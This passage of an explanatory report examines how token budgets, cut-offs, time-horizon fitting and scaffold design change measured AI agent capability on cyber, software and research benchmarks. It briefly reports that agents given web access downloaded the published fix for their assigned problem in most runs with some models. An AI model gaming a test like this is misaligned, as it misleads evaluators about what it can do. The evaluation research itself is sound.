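| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

For both large gains, the spread across models is almost as large as the average, so the extra tokens helped some models much more than others. The FrontierMath figure is also based on only 12 tasks, each worth more than eight points, and the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the agent was told whether its answers were right and 8.3 points when it wasn't.

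McFadyen and colleagues concluded that raising budgets beyond the usual level improves scores little on both software benchmarks. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, where nearly doubling a large budget hardly changed the score. It's less convincing for TerminalBench, where the score rose 1.3 points with a budget increase of only 37%. That is a steep rate of improvement, closer to FrontierMath's than to SWE-Bench Pro's. According to the plateau test, all six models were also still improving on TerminalBench at the cap.

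*More compute, more capability*, a later post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), seems to conflict with these small gains. Published in July 2026, it reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the different starting points. Public evaluations of TerminalBench limit each task to between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, which McFadyen and colleagues converted into roughly 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens. For SWE-Bench Pro, they converted limits of 50 to 250 turns into 0.5 to 16 million tokens. They then measured the gain from the top of each range. On SWE-Bench Pro, the study therefore measures the gain from 16 to 30 million tokens, while the July post measures it from 1 to 10 million. The curve is nearly flat from 16 to 30 million tokens but climbs from 1 to 10 million.

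The units probably differ too, with the July post giving relative increases and the study giving percentage points. The post reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, starting from 1 million tokens. The study found a gain of 11.9 points starting from only 64,000 tokens. If both used the same runs, the gain from the later start can't be larger in points, because a cumulative curve never falls. Final scores on the software benchmarks are about two-thirds, so a 25% relative increase there is about 13 points.

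The lower starting point better describes most published TerminalBench results, though neither is wrong. TerminalBench's median time limit is 15 minutes, so most tasks stop near the bottom of the converted range.

### How the failed runs ended

The plateau test gave very different results across the benchmarks. All ten models tested on the Cyber CTFs were still improving at 50 million tokens, while all six tested on HealthBench had levelled off before 16,000. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern, which is unsurprising when two runs can change the test's result.

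The reasons runs stopped help explain these differences. On TerminalBench with oracle feedback, 39% of the failed runs had used their entire budget. These runs are censored in the strict sense, and some might have succeeded if they had continued. On SWE-Bench Pro, only about 1% of the failed runs had used their entire budget, and the rest ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer. A cap of 60 million tokens would have changed almost none of those results.

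That doesn't prove that the agents had reached their limit. GPT-4o-mini, which compared the submissions, may have misjudged some of them, and an agent repeating itself might try something else with a better prompt. McFadyen and colleagues describe weak gains as a property of their setup. But a shortage of tokens was not the obstacle in those runs.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher for several reasons, with different implications for cut-offs. McFadyen and colleagues separated three of them. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how few output tokens it needs to solve them.

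In a hypothetical evaluation of ten tasks with five runs each, an older model has four tasks within reach and succeeds in 12 of its 20 runs on them. A newer model has six tasks within reach and succeeds in 24 of 30 runs. Reach has risen from 40% to 60% and reliability from 60% to 80%. Leaving aside one-off successes, the score is the product of the two, so it has doubled from 24% to 48%. Efficiency determines how early in the budget the successes come and isn't part of that product.

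The researchers estimated how a model's release date affects each quantity for a task of average difficulty. For each benchmark, the table shows the fitted difference between the oldest and newest models tested, with token use converted from the logarithmic scale the researchers used.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber CTFs | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
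| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | −49% |

The newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks and were more reliable on five. On the Cyber CTFs, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, both gains were mostly on the harder tasks. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks, but it is hard to compare because a model that solves harder tasks will often need more tokens for them. On the 27 Cyber CTFs that every model could solve, the token saving was about 60%, compared with 75% on the full set. The FrontierMath figures are again the least certain, since only four of the 12 problems could be solved by every model.

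Older models failed many of the tasks that newer models solved, even at the largest token budgets tested, which suggests that newer models are not merely faster. If they were, older models would catch up when given more tokens, and a tight cut-off would exaggerate the progress between them. On the Cyber CTFs, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, newer models also gained more than older ones from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to succeed, so a tight cut-off hides more of what newer models can do on those benchmarks. On the other three benchmarks, newer models gained hardly any more from each increase than older ones did.

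Newer models do better on average, but AISI reports that they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Late successes on cyber tasks

The cyber results come from work that AISI began earlier with Irregular, a company that runs security evaluations. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests on each organisation's private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

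Until late 2025, runs with larger token budgets mostly cost more without succeeding more often, because agents lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly. Models released from November 2025 onwards made use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Success rose by about the same number of points with each doubling of the budget. AISI illustrates what that could mean for a safety assessment with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add a little over five points. At that rate, the next five points would take another 50 million tokens, and the five after that another 100 million.

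Individual runs were cheap. At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs cost up to $20 for most hard tasks and nearly $100 for a few. The expense comes from the number of runs. At $10 each, five runs on each of 71 tasks cost $3,550 per model. AISI also cautions that the samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it couldn't fully separate the models' contribution from the scaffolds'.

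Irregular proposes using cost per success to choose a budget. With a very small budget there are few successes, so each one is expensive. As the budget grows, the cost per success falls, then eventually rises as more money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants many successes cheaply, but it can be far below the point where the success rate plateaus. Agent Q in the previous section has its lowest cost per success at $2 per task, where it solves 25% of tasks, but it solves 72% with more money.

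The Last Ones is the clearest case of a cut-off hiding an ability. AISI estimates that this 32-step exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of the models tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded only failures, and repeating the runs would have strengthened the false conclusion that the models could not complete the exercise.

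The exercise also records how many steps an agent completes, which reveals two kinds of plateau. According to McFadyen and colleagues, three of the five models tested were still progressing at the largest budget. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off apparently because it couldn't get further, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had done so because it was already completing most of the steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both this exercise and another of AISI's simulated networks. These results come from one exercise with five runs per model, so small differences between the models mean little.

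### Runs that last for days

Tasks that would take a person weeks need even larger budgets. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, agents must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original program, read its documentation and test its version against some of the examples used for scoring. It has no internet access, and Epoch AI holds back about a third of the tests so that agents can't succeed just by memorising the visible outputs.

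The original study limited most runs to one billion tokens, with a higher limit for the largest programs. The public leaderboard now allows ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI help would need two to 17 weeks to do the same. Many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10, which would have stopped the gotree run at less than 4% of its final cost.

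The result also shows how the scoring rule can interact with the budget. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every test. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an obscure case involving dates, so they count as failures.

Models still failed some tasks even with large budgets. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 led the original results with 56% and that every model failed on the most complex programs. Epoch AI warns that the models had probably seen the original source code in training. It doubts that memory explains most of the successes, because agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had memorised.

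FrontierML, a benchmark that Induction Labs released in October 2026, varies money instead of tokens. It has 21 tasks in which an agent builds or improves a machine-learning model. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes the setup: each agent gets 12 hours on an ordinary computer and a wallet of $10, $50 or $200 for computing power and data. (Synthetic Sciences has since released an unrelated benchmark with the same name.)

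EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports how two models scored with different budgets. With the $10 wallet, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a score of 45.4. Its score rose to 52.4 when it had $50 to spend, and to 58.8 when it had $200. It gained 10.0 points per tenfold increase in budget between the first two scores and 10.6 between the last two, so its improvement hadn't started to level off. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 25.5 with $10 to 29.6 with $200, or about 3 points per tenfold increase. If Induction Labs had tested the models only with $10, it would have found a gap of 20 points between them instead of 29.

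Time limits can even reverse a ranking. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares agents that try to improve how a small language model learns, and measures how much of the distance to the human record they close. Claude Fable 5 had closed about 41% of that distance after 24 hours and 82% after 8.7 days. Claude Sonnet 5 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 after 24 hours, with about 25% against 16%, but Opus's best result was 39% and Sonnet's was 27%. The Opus run was a day longer, so the final comparison isn't quite fair, though Sonnet had barely improved on its second day. Bespoke Labs' *Introducing AutoResearchExam* also found that different models did best over different stretches of time.

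### When extra spending doesn't help

Larger budgets do not guarantee that an agent will succeed. HealthBench is the clearest example, because its runs could use more than 600 times the usual budget and the average score rose by only a third of a point. AISI suggests that more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. An agent in a medical conversation has no test to run, which may explain the small gain. McFadyen and colleagues add other possible explanations, including a lack of medical knowledge, an unsuitable scaffold and a limit in how finely the judge can score answers.

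*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues more generally that returns diminish and that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. Diminishing returns are compatible with everything above, since log-linear returns also shrink with each extra dollar. The claim about levelling off fits HealthBench but not the Cyber CTFs, where no tested model had levelled off at 50 million tokens. The point at which performance levels off depends on the model and the kind of task, so there is no single token count after which evaluators can safely stop.

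Some older agents did level off early, even on technical work. In *RE-Bench*, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. The experts gained more from extra time and narrowly overtook the agents at eight hours. AISI noted in March that METR's results suggested that very large budgets helped less on some software tasks than on cyber tasks.

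Longer runs can also make results worse, which cumulative curves can't show. An agent that finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one still counts as a success, because the curve counts only the first correct submission. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where agents often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. SWE-Bench Pro scores didn't change, because agents that found a working solution kept it.

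Two studies cited as background, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* by Gema and colleagues and *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* by Laban and colleagues, examine how greater length can harm performance. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* results point the same way, since higher reasoning settings often failed to raise accuracy. However, that experiment varied how much the models reasoned, not when the evaluator stopped them. A model can do worse when pushed to think longer about each step and still benefit from being allowed more steps.

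The cumulative curve describes what a user could obtain when a test suite can pick out the correct attempt. If nobody can recognise the correct answer, the score of the final submission is more realistic, and a larger budget may lower that score.

### When a failure at the cut-off is informative

How much a failure reveals depends on how many successes usually come late. Let p be the probability that the agent would solve the task with an unlimited budget, and F the share of those eventual successes that arrive before the cut-off. A run fails at the cut-off with probability 1 − pF. The probability that such a run would have succeeded later is

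p × (1 − F) / (1 − pF)

Suppose p, the chance that a run would succeed without a cut-off, is 60%. If 90% of successes arrive before the cut-off, a run that has failed by then would have had a 13% chance of succeeding with more time, so the failure is fairly good evidence that the agent couldn't do the task. If only half arrive in time, that chance is 43%, and the failure is only weak evidence.

Evaluators can't observe F at the budget they normally use. They can estimate it by running a sample of tasks with a much larger budget and recording when the agent succeeds, though this misses any successes that would need an even larger budget. The sample has to resemble the tasks in question because AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. An estimate from half-hour tasks would be far too optimistic for a 20-hour task. The estimate also has to come from the same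 model, since the older models on FrontierMath levelled off where the newer ones didn't. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether raising the budget still extends what a model can do.

How a run ended also helps show whether the cut-off affected the result. An agent that submitted the same wrong answer three times with most of its budget unspent probably failed for a reason other than the token limit, while one that was still completing new steps when the evaluator stopped it may have needed only more time. On a task like The Last Ones, the number of steps completed distinguishes these cases, but both agents would score zero on a benchmark that records only success or failure.

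## How does the budget change time-horizon estimates and the measured pace of progress?

A time horizon comes from a logistic curve fitted to an agent's results on tasks of many lengths. Longer tasks usually take more tokens, so a fixed budget stops them first and changes the curve's shape. A cut-off that stopped short and long tasks equally often would only lower the whole curve. The horizon therefore depends on the budget, and so does the apparent rate of progress if newer models use extra tokens better than older ones.

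### How a cut-off bends the success curve

Suppose an agent would have a 50% time horizon of four hours with unlimited tokens, but the evaluator sets the same token cap for every task. Of the runs that would succeed without the cap, all succeed within it on 15-minute tasks, but only one in ten does on 16-hour tasks.

| Time a person needs | Success with no cap | Share of those successes within the cap | Measured success |
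|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 10% | 2% |

With equal numbers of runs at each length, a logistic curve fitted to the last column crosses 50% at about an hour and 50 minutes, less than half the true horizon. The 80% horizon falls less, from an hour to about 44 minutes, because fewer runs hit the cap on shorter tasks. The fitted curve is also steeper than the true one, so someone who saw only the measured results would think the agent becomes unreliable quickly as tasks get longer, although much of that drop comes from the cap.

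### Tokens needed and human time

How much a cap distorts the curve depends on how fast token use rises with task length. AISI measured this rise on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks by plotting the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each task against the time a skilled person would need. The software results came from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the cyber results from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

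Longer tasks needed more tokens even in the cheapest successful runs. AISI takes this to mean that the work itself sets a minimum, and that inefficient agents aren't the whole explanation. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, though, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields. The fitted relationship is a power law:

fewest tokens = c × h^a

Here h is the human time, c is a constant and the exponent a is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If a is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice the tokens, and if a is 0.7, it needs about 60% more.

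AISI also gives rough figures that don't match that exponent. It estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. An increase from a thousand tokens to a million for a task 60 times as long implies an exponent of about 1.7 (log 1,000 divided by log 60). The same thousandfold increase from an hour to a 40-hour week implies about 1.9. Even if the one-minute task took 9,000 tokens and the hour-long task only one million, the exponent would be 1.15. With an exponent of 1, a one-minute task that takes 5,000 tokens would imply 300,000 tokens for an hour and 12 million for a working week, far short of billions.

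AISI doesn't reconcile the two sets of numbers in its post, and describes the full analysis as forthcoming. The rough figures may refer to ordinary runs rather than those that used the fewest tokens, or to other benchmarks such as MirrorCode, where AISI mentions a run of up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. The fitted exponent could also be too low, because a task that needs more tokens than any agent was allowed has no successful run and can't appear on the chart. The long tasks that do appear are then the ones that need unusually few tokens, which flattens the line.

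For cyber tasks, another AISI result fits the exponent better than it fits the rough figures. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, on every attempt, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks with estimated human times of eight hours or more within 2.5 million tokens. If each hour of human work required millions of tokens, the model would have run out long before finishing. With an exponent of 1 and 5,000 tokens per minute of human time, an eight-hour task needs 2.4 million tokens, just under that limit. This is only a rough check, because AISI has few human timings for those six tasks and the tasks may be easier than their ratings suggest.

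### Horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

AISI then estimated 80% horizons on its cyber tasks at two budgets. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Twenty times the tokens therefore bought seven times the horizon, which gives an elasticity of

log(14/2) / log(50/2.5) = log 7 / log 20 ≈ 0.65

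At that rate, each doubling of the budget lengthens the horizon by a little under 60%. For one recent model that AISI highlights, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, an elasticity of 0.6.

These increases are smaller than the power law would suggest. If tokens were the only obstacle, an exponent of 1 would allow tasks 20 times as long, and an exponent of 0.7 about 70 times as long. Either the agents were also failing the longer tasks for other reasons, or token needs rise faster than the fitted exponent implies. The 14-hour figure is also uncertain because it extrapolates beyond the tested tasks, the longest of which took 12 hours when AISI described the suite in its earlier post.

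The larger budget also increased the measured pace of progress. Among models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. If the larger budget had multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor, the trend line would have moved up without getting steeper.

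Suppose an older model's horizon rises from 30 minutes to 90 minutes with the larger budget, while a newer model's rises from 2 hours to 14 hours. The newer model's horizon is then four times as long as the older model's at the small budget (two doublings) and 9.3 times as long at the large budget (3.2 doublings). The time between the two releases is the same in both cases, so measured progress is about 60% faster at the large budget.

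AISI's best-known figure for progress on cyber tasks, a doubling of the time horizon every 4.7 months, comes from the 2.5-million-token budget. Dividing it by 1.6 would not give the doubling time at 50 million tokens, because the 4.7-month figure covers models released since late 2024 and the 60% comparison covers only the past year. The pace at the smaller budget has also changed. AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend had predicted.

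Equal proportional increases in the time horizon aren't equal increases in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If cyber tasks follow the same pattern, a budget increase that helps only slightly could multiply a weak model's horizon. The rise from 2 to 14 hours is outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes where difficulty barely changes.

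### Why AISI keeps a low cap

AISI knows that 2.5 million tokens is too few to reveal everything its models can do. It says it keeps the limit constant so that results are comparable over time, and because without a limit the success rates are so high that it can't calculate time horizons.

A logistic fit can only estimate a model's time horizon if the model fails some tasks. If a model solves every task up to 12 hours, an 80% horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 200 hours, so there is no best estimate. Lowering the budget causes failures, which give the curve a drop to fit. AISI's simple scaffold has a similar effect.

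The resulting horizon partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens. GPT-5.5, for example, always solved five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. The token budget alone caused its failures on that task, and those failures limited its estimated horizon.

The cap has also begun to fail at its purpose. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks every time even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, so the upper limit of its estimated horizon is very uncertain. AISI could lower the cap again, but the results would then depend more on how efficiently a model uses tokens and less on its ability. Harder tasks would be a better solution, and AISI is developing new ones.

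AISI's later time-horizon estimates at 50 million tokens required a different method, a penalised logistic fit. The penalty discourages extreme parameter values, so the fit gives a finite horizon even when a model hardly ever fails. With so few failures, the estimate depends partly on the strength of the penalty, which is another reason to treat the 14 hours as approximate.

### METR's limits and its longer tasks

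METR tries to keep its token limits from determining the result. It first tests scaffolds for a new model on a small development set and fixes failures caused by the setup. It then runs the full suite under token and time limits, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens. METR's description of the procedure gives no figures for either limit.

A plateau in the average success rate is weak evidence that a token limit is high enough for the longest tasks, because they have little effect on the average. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took people 16 hours or more. If a larger budget turned all five from certain failures into certain successes, the average success rate would rise by just 2.2 percentage points, which could easily look like a plateau. Yet those five tasks strongly influence the estimated horizon of a leading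 model. It would be more convincing to check whether the success rate has levelled off on the long tasks alone.

METR's and AISI's results seem to support each other, but the two organizations set budgets differently. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizons for software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own figure of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. AISI holds the budget fixed at a level it considers too low, while METR tries to give each model enough. Newer models in METR's trend may therefore have used far more tokens than older ones.

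For the strongest models, the shortage of long tasks matters at least as much as the budget. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, a wider range than the sevenfold difference between AISI's two budgets. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." Metavert reports that METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

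These intervals don't include the effect of the budget. METR calculates them by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the existing results, so a run that stopped at the token limit counts as a failure in every sample that includes it.

METR has since extended its tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks are hard enough for the strongest models to fail, so METR can again put an upper limit on their horizons. But with AISI's exponents, tasks ten times as long need five to ten times as many tokens, so a token limit that was ample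 for the old suite could cut off many runs on the new one.

A lack of tokens may not be the main problem on the open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Extra tokens seem to help least when agents can't check their own work, and an agent can't test whether METR's staff will find its evaluation useful.

Companies can also measure progress on their own staff's work, where the budget isn't fixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But the median researcher's daily use of the agents also rose 62% from September to October, to $2,400 at list prices. The rise in success may therefore reflect larger budgets as well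 as better models.

### Modelling stopped runs instead of counting them as failures

A run that reaches the cap counts as a failure if the evaluator wants to know what an agent can do with 2.5 million tokens. For estimating what the agent could do with more, the run is better treated as censored, meaning that it shows only that the agent had not succeeded by the cap. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, has methods for such data.

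Suppose an evaluator runs one task 20 times, and eight runs succeed within 2 million tokens. Of the other 12, six stop at their limit of 2 million. The remaining six have a limit of 10 million, and three of them succeed before reaching it. If all the stopped runs count as failures, the success rate is 11 out of 20, or 55%.

The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool of survival analysis, estimates the success rate in stages. After 2 million tokens, 12 of the 20 runs, or 60%, were still unsolved. Half of the six runs that continued were still unsolved at 10 million. The estimated share unsolved at 10 million is therefore 60% × 50% = 30%, which makes the estimated success rate 70%. The method assumes that the six runs stopped at 2 million would have done as well as the six that continued.

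Treating the six stopped runs as censored is reasonable if the evaluator assigned the limits at random, but not if someone stopped the runs because they looked hopeless. The same problem arises when a rule ends a run because the agent keeps submitting the same answer. Such an agent is probably less likely to succeed than one still trying new things, so treating its run as censored would make the estimate too high.

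If every run has the same token cap, the Kaplan–Meier method can't estimate success beyond it, because no run went further. The evaluator has to assume a shape for the rest of the curve. One way is to fit p, the share of runs that would ever succeed, together with F(t), the share of those successes that arrive within t tokens. A run that succeeds after t tokens contributes p × f(t) to the likelihood, where f is the density of F, and a run stopped at c tokens without succeeding contributes 1 − p × F(c).

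The answer can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. In the table below, the first curve levels off at 80%, while the second assumes that every run eventually succeeds and that the number of tokens needed follows a log-normal distribution.

| Budget in tokens | Levels off at 80% | Every run eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million | 13% | 10% |
| 2.5 million | 23% | 22% |
| 5 million | 40% | 40% |
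| 10 million | 60% | 60% |
| 20 million | 75% | 78% |
| 80 million | 80% | 96% |

The two curves differ by 16 points at 80 million tokens, but an evaluator could hardly tell them apart from 100 runs capped at 10 million. A few much longer runs would help more than a better statistical model. Estimating a time horizon also requires letting p and F vary with task length. If the cap stops nearly every run on the longest tasks, the estimates for those tasks are extrapolated almost entirely from shorter ones.

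The human times behind a time horizon have a censoring problem too. A person who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish the task, but METR averages only the successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The usual assumption that censoring is unrelated to how long the task would have taken is doubtful here, since people tend to give up when they are struggling.

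The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. Errors in human times tend to shift the horizons of old and new models by similar factors, so they have little effect on the trend. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could be an exception, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data. Token budgets can change the trend much more, because newer models gain the most from a higher limit.

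## How much do prompts, scaffolds and tools change the result?

Evaluators can also raise an agent's score by changing its prompt, tools, scaffold or settings, or by training the model further. Such a change can have three kinds of effect. Agent Q from the earlier example solves 55% of tasks at $8, 70% at $16 and never more than 72%. A prompt that makes Q work longer, spending $16 instead of $8, only moves it along its curve, from 55% to 70%. A scaffold that halves Q's costs shifts the curve, so Q reaches 70% at $8 but still levels off at 72%. A tool that lets Q solve tasks it couldn't solve at any price raises the curve, including its plateau.

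The prompt that makes the agent work longer and the cheaper scaffold both raise the score from 55% to 70%, so an evaluator has to record costs as well as scores to tell them apart. To show that the plateau has risen, an evaluator needs results at several budgets, which many studies of elicitation don't have.

### Gains expressed as training compute

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) compares such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to improve it as much without the enhancement. If a tool raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and a model of the same design trained with eight times the compute scores 50% without the tool, the tool's gain is eight. Most of the enhancements surveyed had gains above five, and some had gains above twenty.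 In 2024, METR measured the effect of post-training enhancements on its own agent tasks.

More elicitation can greatly raise a model's score on a single benchmark. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a 2025 result from Pimpale and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

The compute-equivalent gain leaves out what each run costs, so an enhancement equivalent to eight times the training compute might also make every task ten times as expensive. The measure also works best when an enhancement helps every model by a similar amount. Later experiments that held the model fixed found that enhancements often don't, and that the same scaffold can help one model and hurt another.

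### Instructions and plans

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simple scaffold and changed one part at a time. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model on SWE-bench Verified and on a set of command-line tasks. In the planning condition, they prompted the model to write a plan before acting, and the scaffold showed it the current plan on every turn.

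Planning helped weaker models keep going long enough to attempt a change to the code, which raised both their success and their cost. Stronger models would have attempted the change anyway. For them, planning mainly reduced repeated checking afterwards, which lowered their costs and hardly changed their accuracy. The same instructions therefore improved the stronger models' trade-off between cost and accuracy, while at least part of the weaker models' gain came from spending more.

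Planning can also lower a model's score. On the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for general assistants, Starace tried a scaffold in which the model first writes a full plan and then carries it out in a fresh conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered 22.6% of the questions correctly this way, about 23 percentage points lower than with its best scaffold.

Long instructions also add to the cost of every turn. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions per call in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode (another coding scaffold), and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. Over 100 turns at Claude Opus 5.5's price for cached input, Claude Code's text would cost about 33 cents and mini-SWE-agent's less than 2 cents. Worked examples in a prompt also add to the cost of every turn.

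### Tools

Fan and colleagues also compared giving models only a command line with adding ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files. The added tools helped models that were poor at writing shell commands. Models that were good at it did about as well with the command line alone, and at much lower cost, because they could combine several operations in one command. The fuller set also checked the agent's code for errors after each edit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

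A strong model can often work around a missing tool. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the shell from Claude Code, the number of problems Claude Opus 5 solved, out of 45 hard ones, changed by at most one.

However, a scaffold with more tools sometimes uses fewer tokens than a bare command line. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent but 1.3 million in Pi, a scaffold with file tools. That version of mini-SWE-agent killed any command after 30 seconds, which may have increased its token use. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million tokens in each of the three scaffolds tested.

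Some tools raise scores without making agents better at the task. When Liu and Han first gave agents web access, the agents downloaded the published fix for the problem they were supposed to solve in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han threw out those runs and blocked network access.

### Context management

Using context windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, Fan and colleagues compared a baseline in which runs simply failed when the window was full with four ways of shortening the history:

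- replacing old tool outputs with short placeholders
- doing the same but letting the agent retrieve the originals
- having the model summarise older material
- using placeholders first and summarising only if the history was still too long

Context management helped most when context windows were small, and most of its benefit came from preventing runs from ending in an overflow. It mainly let agents keep working much as before and get further. The most efficient method overall was to replace earlier content with placeholders before using summaries. Agents rarely retrieved the original content, and being able to do so didn't improve accuracy.

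Counting context overflows can overstate how many failures they cause. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of mini-SWE-agent's 45 runs on the hard problems ended because the history no longer fit in the context window. Liu and Han found that most of these runs were on problems the model also failed with the two scaffolds that shorten the history.

Compressing an agent's context can lower its score if it removes something the agent needs later. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added components one by one to mini-SWE-agent and found that context compression could hurt performance on ProgramBench, where agents write whole programs. The context limit was 350,000 tokens, so these agents probably had less to gain from compression than agents with small context windows.

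### Reasoning effort

The earlier results from desktop tasks showed that a higher reasoning setting doesn't simply move an agent along its curve. The effect also depends on the scaffold. Liu and Han turned off thinking in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and reran it on the 45 hard problems. Its success rate fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, which went from the model's best scaffold to its worst, but rose by 2.2 points in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. Perhaps the fuller scaffolds supply some of the structure that thinking otherwise provides. But 11 points is only about five problems, and the same model's results in one scaffold varied by up to two problems from run to run.

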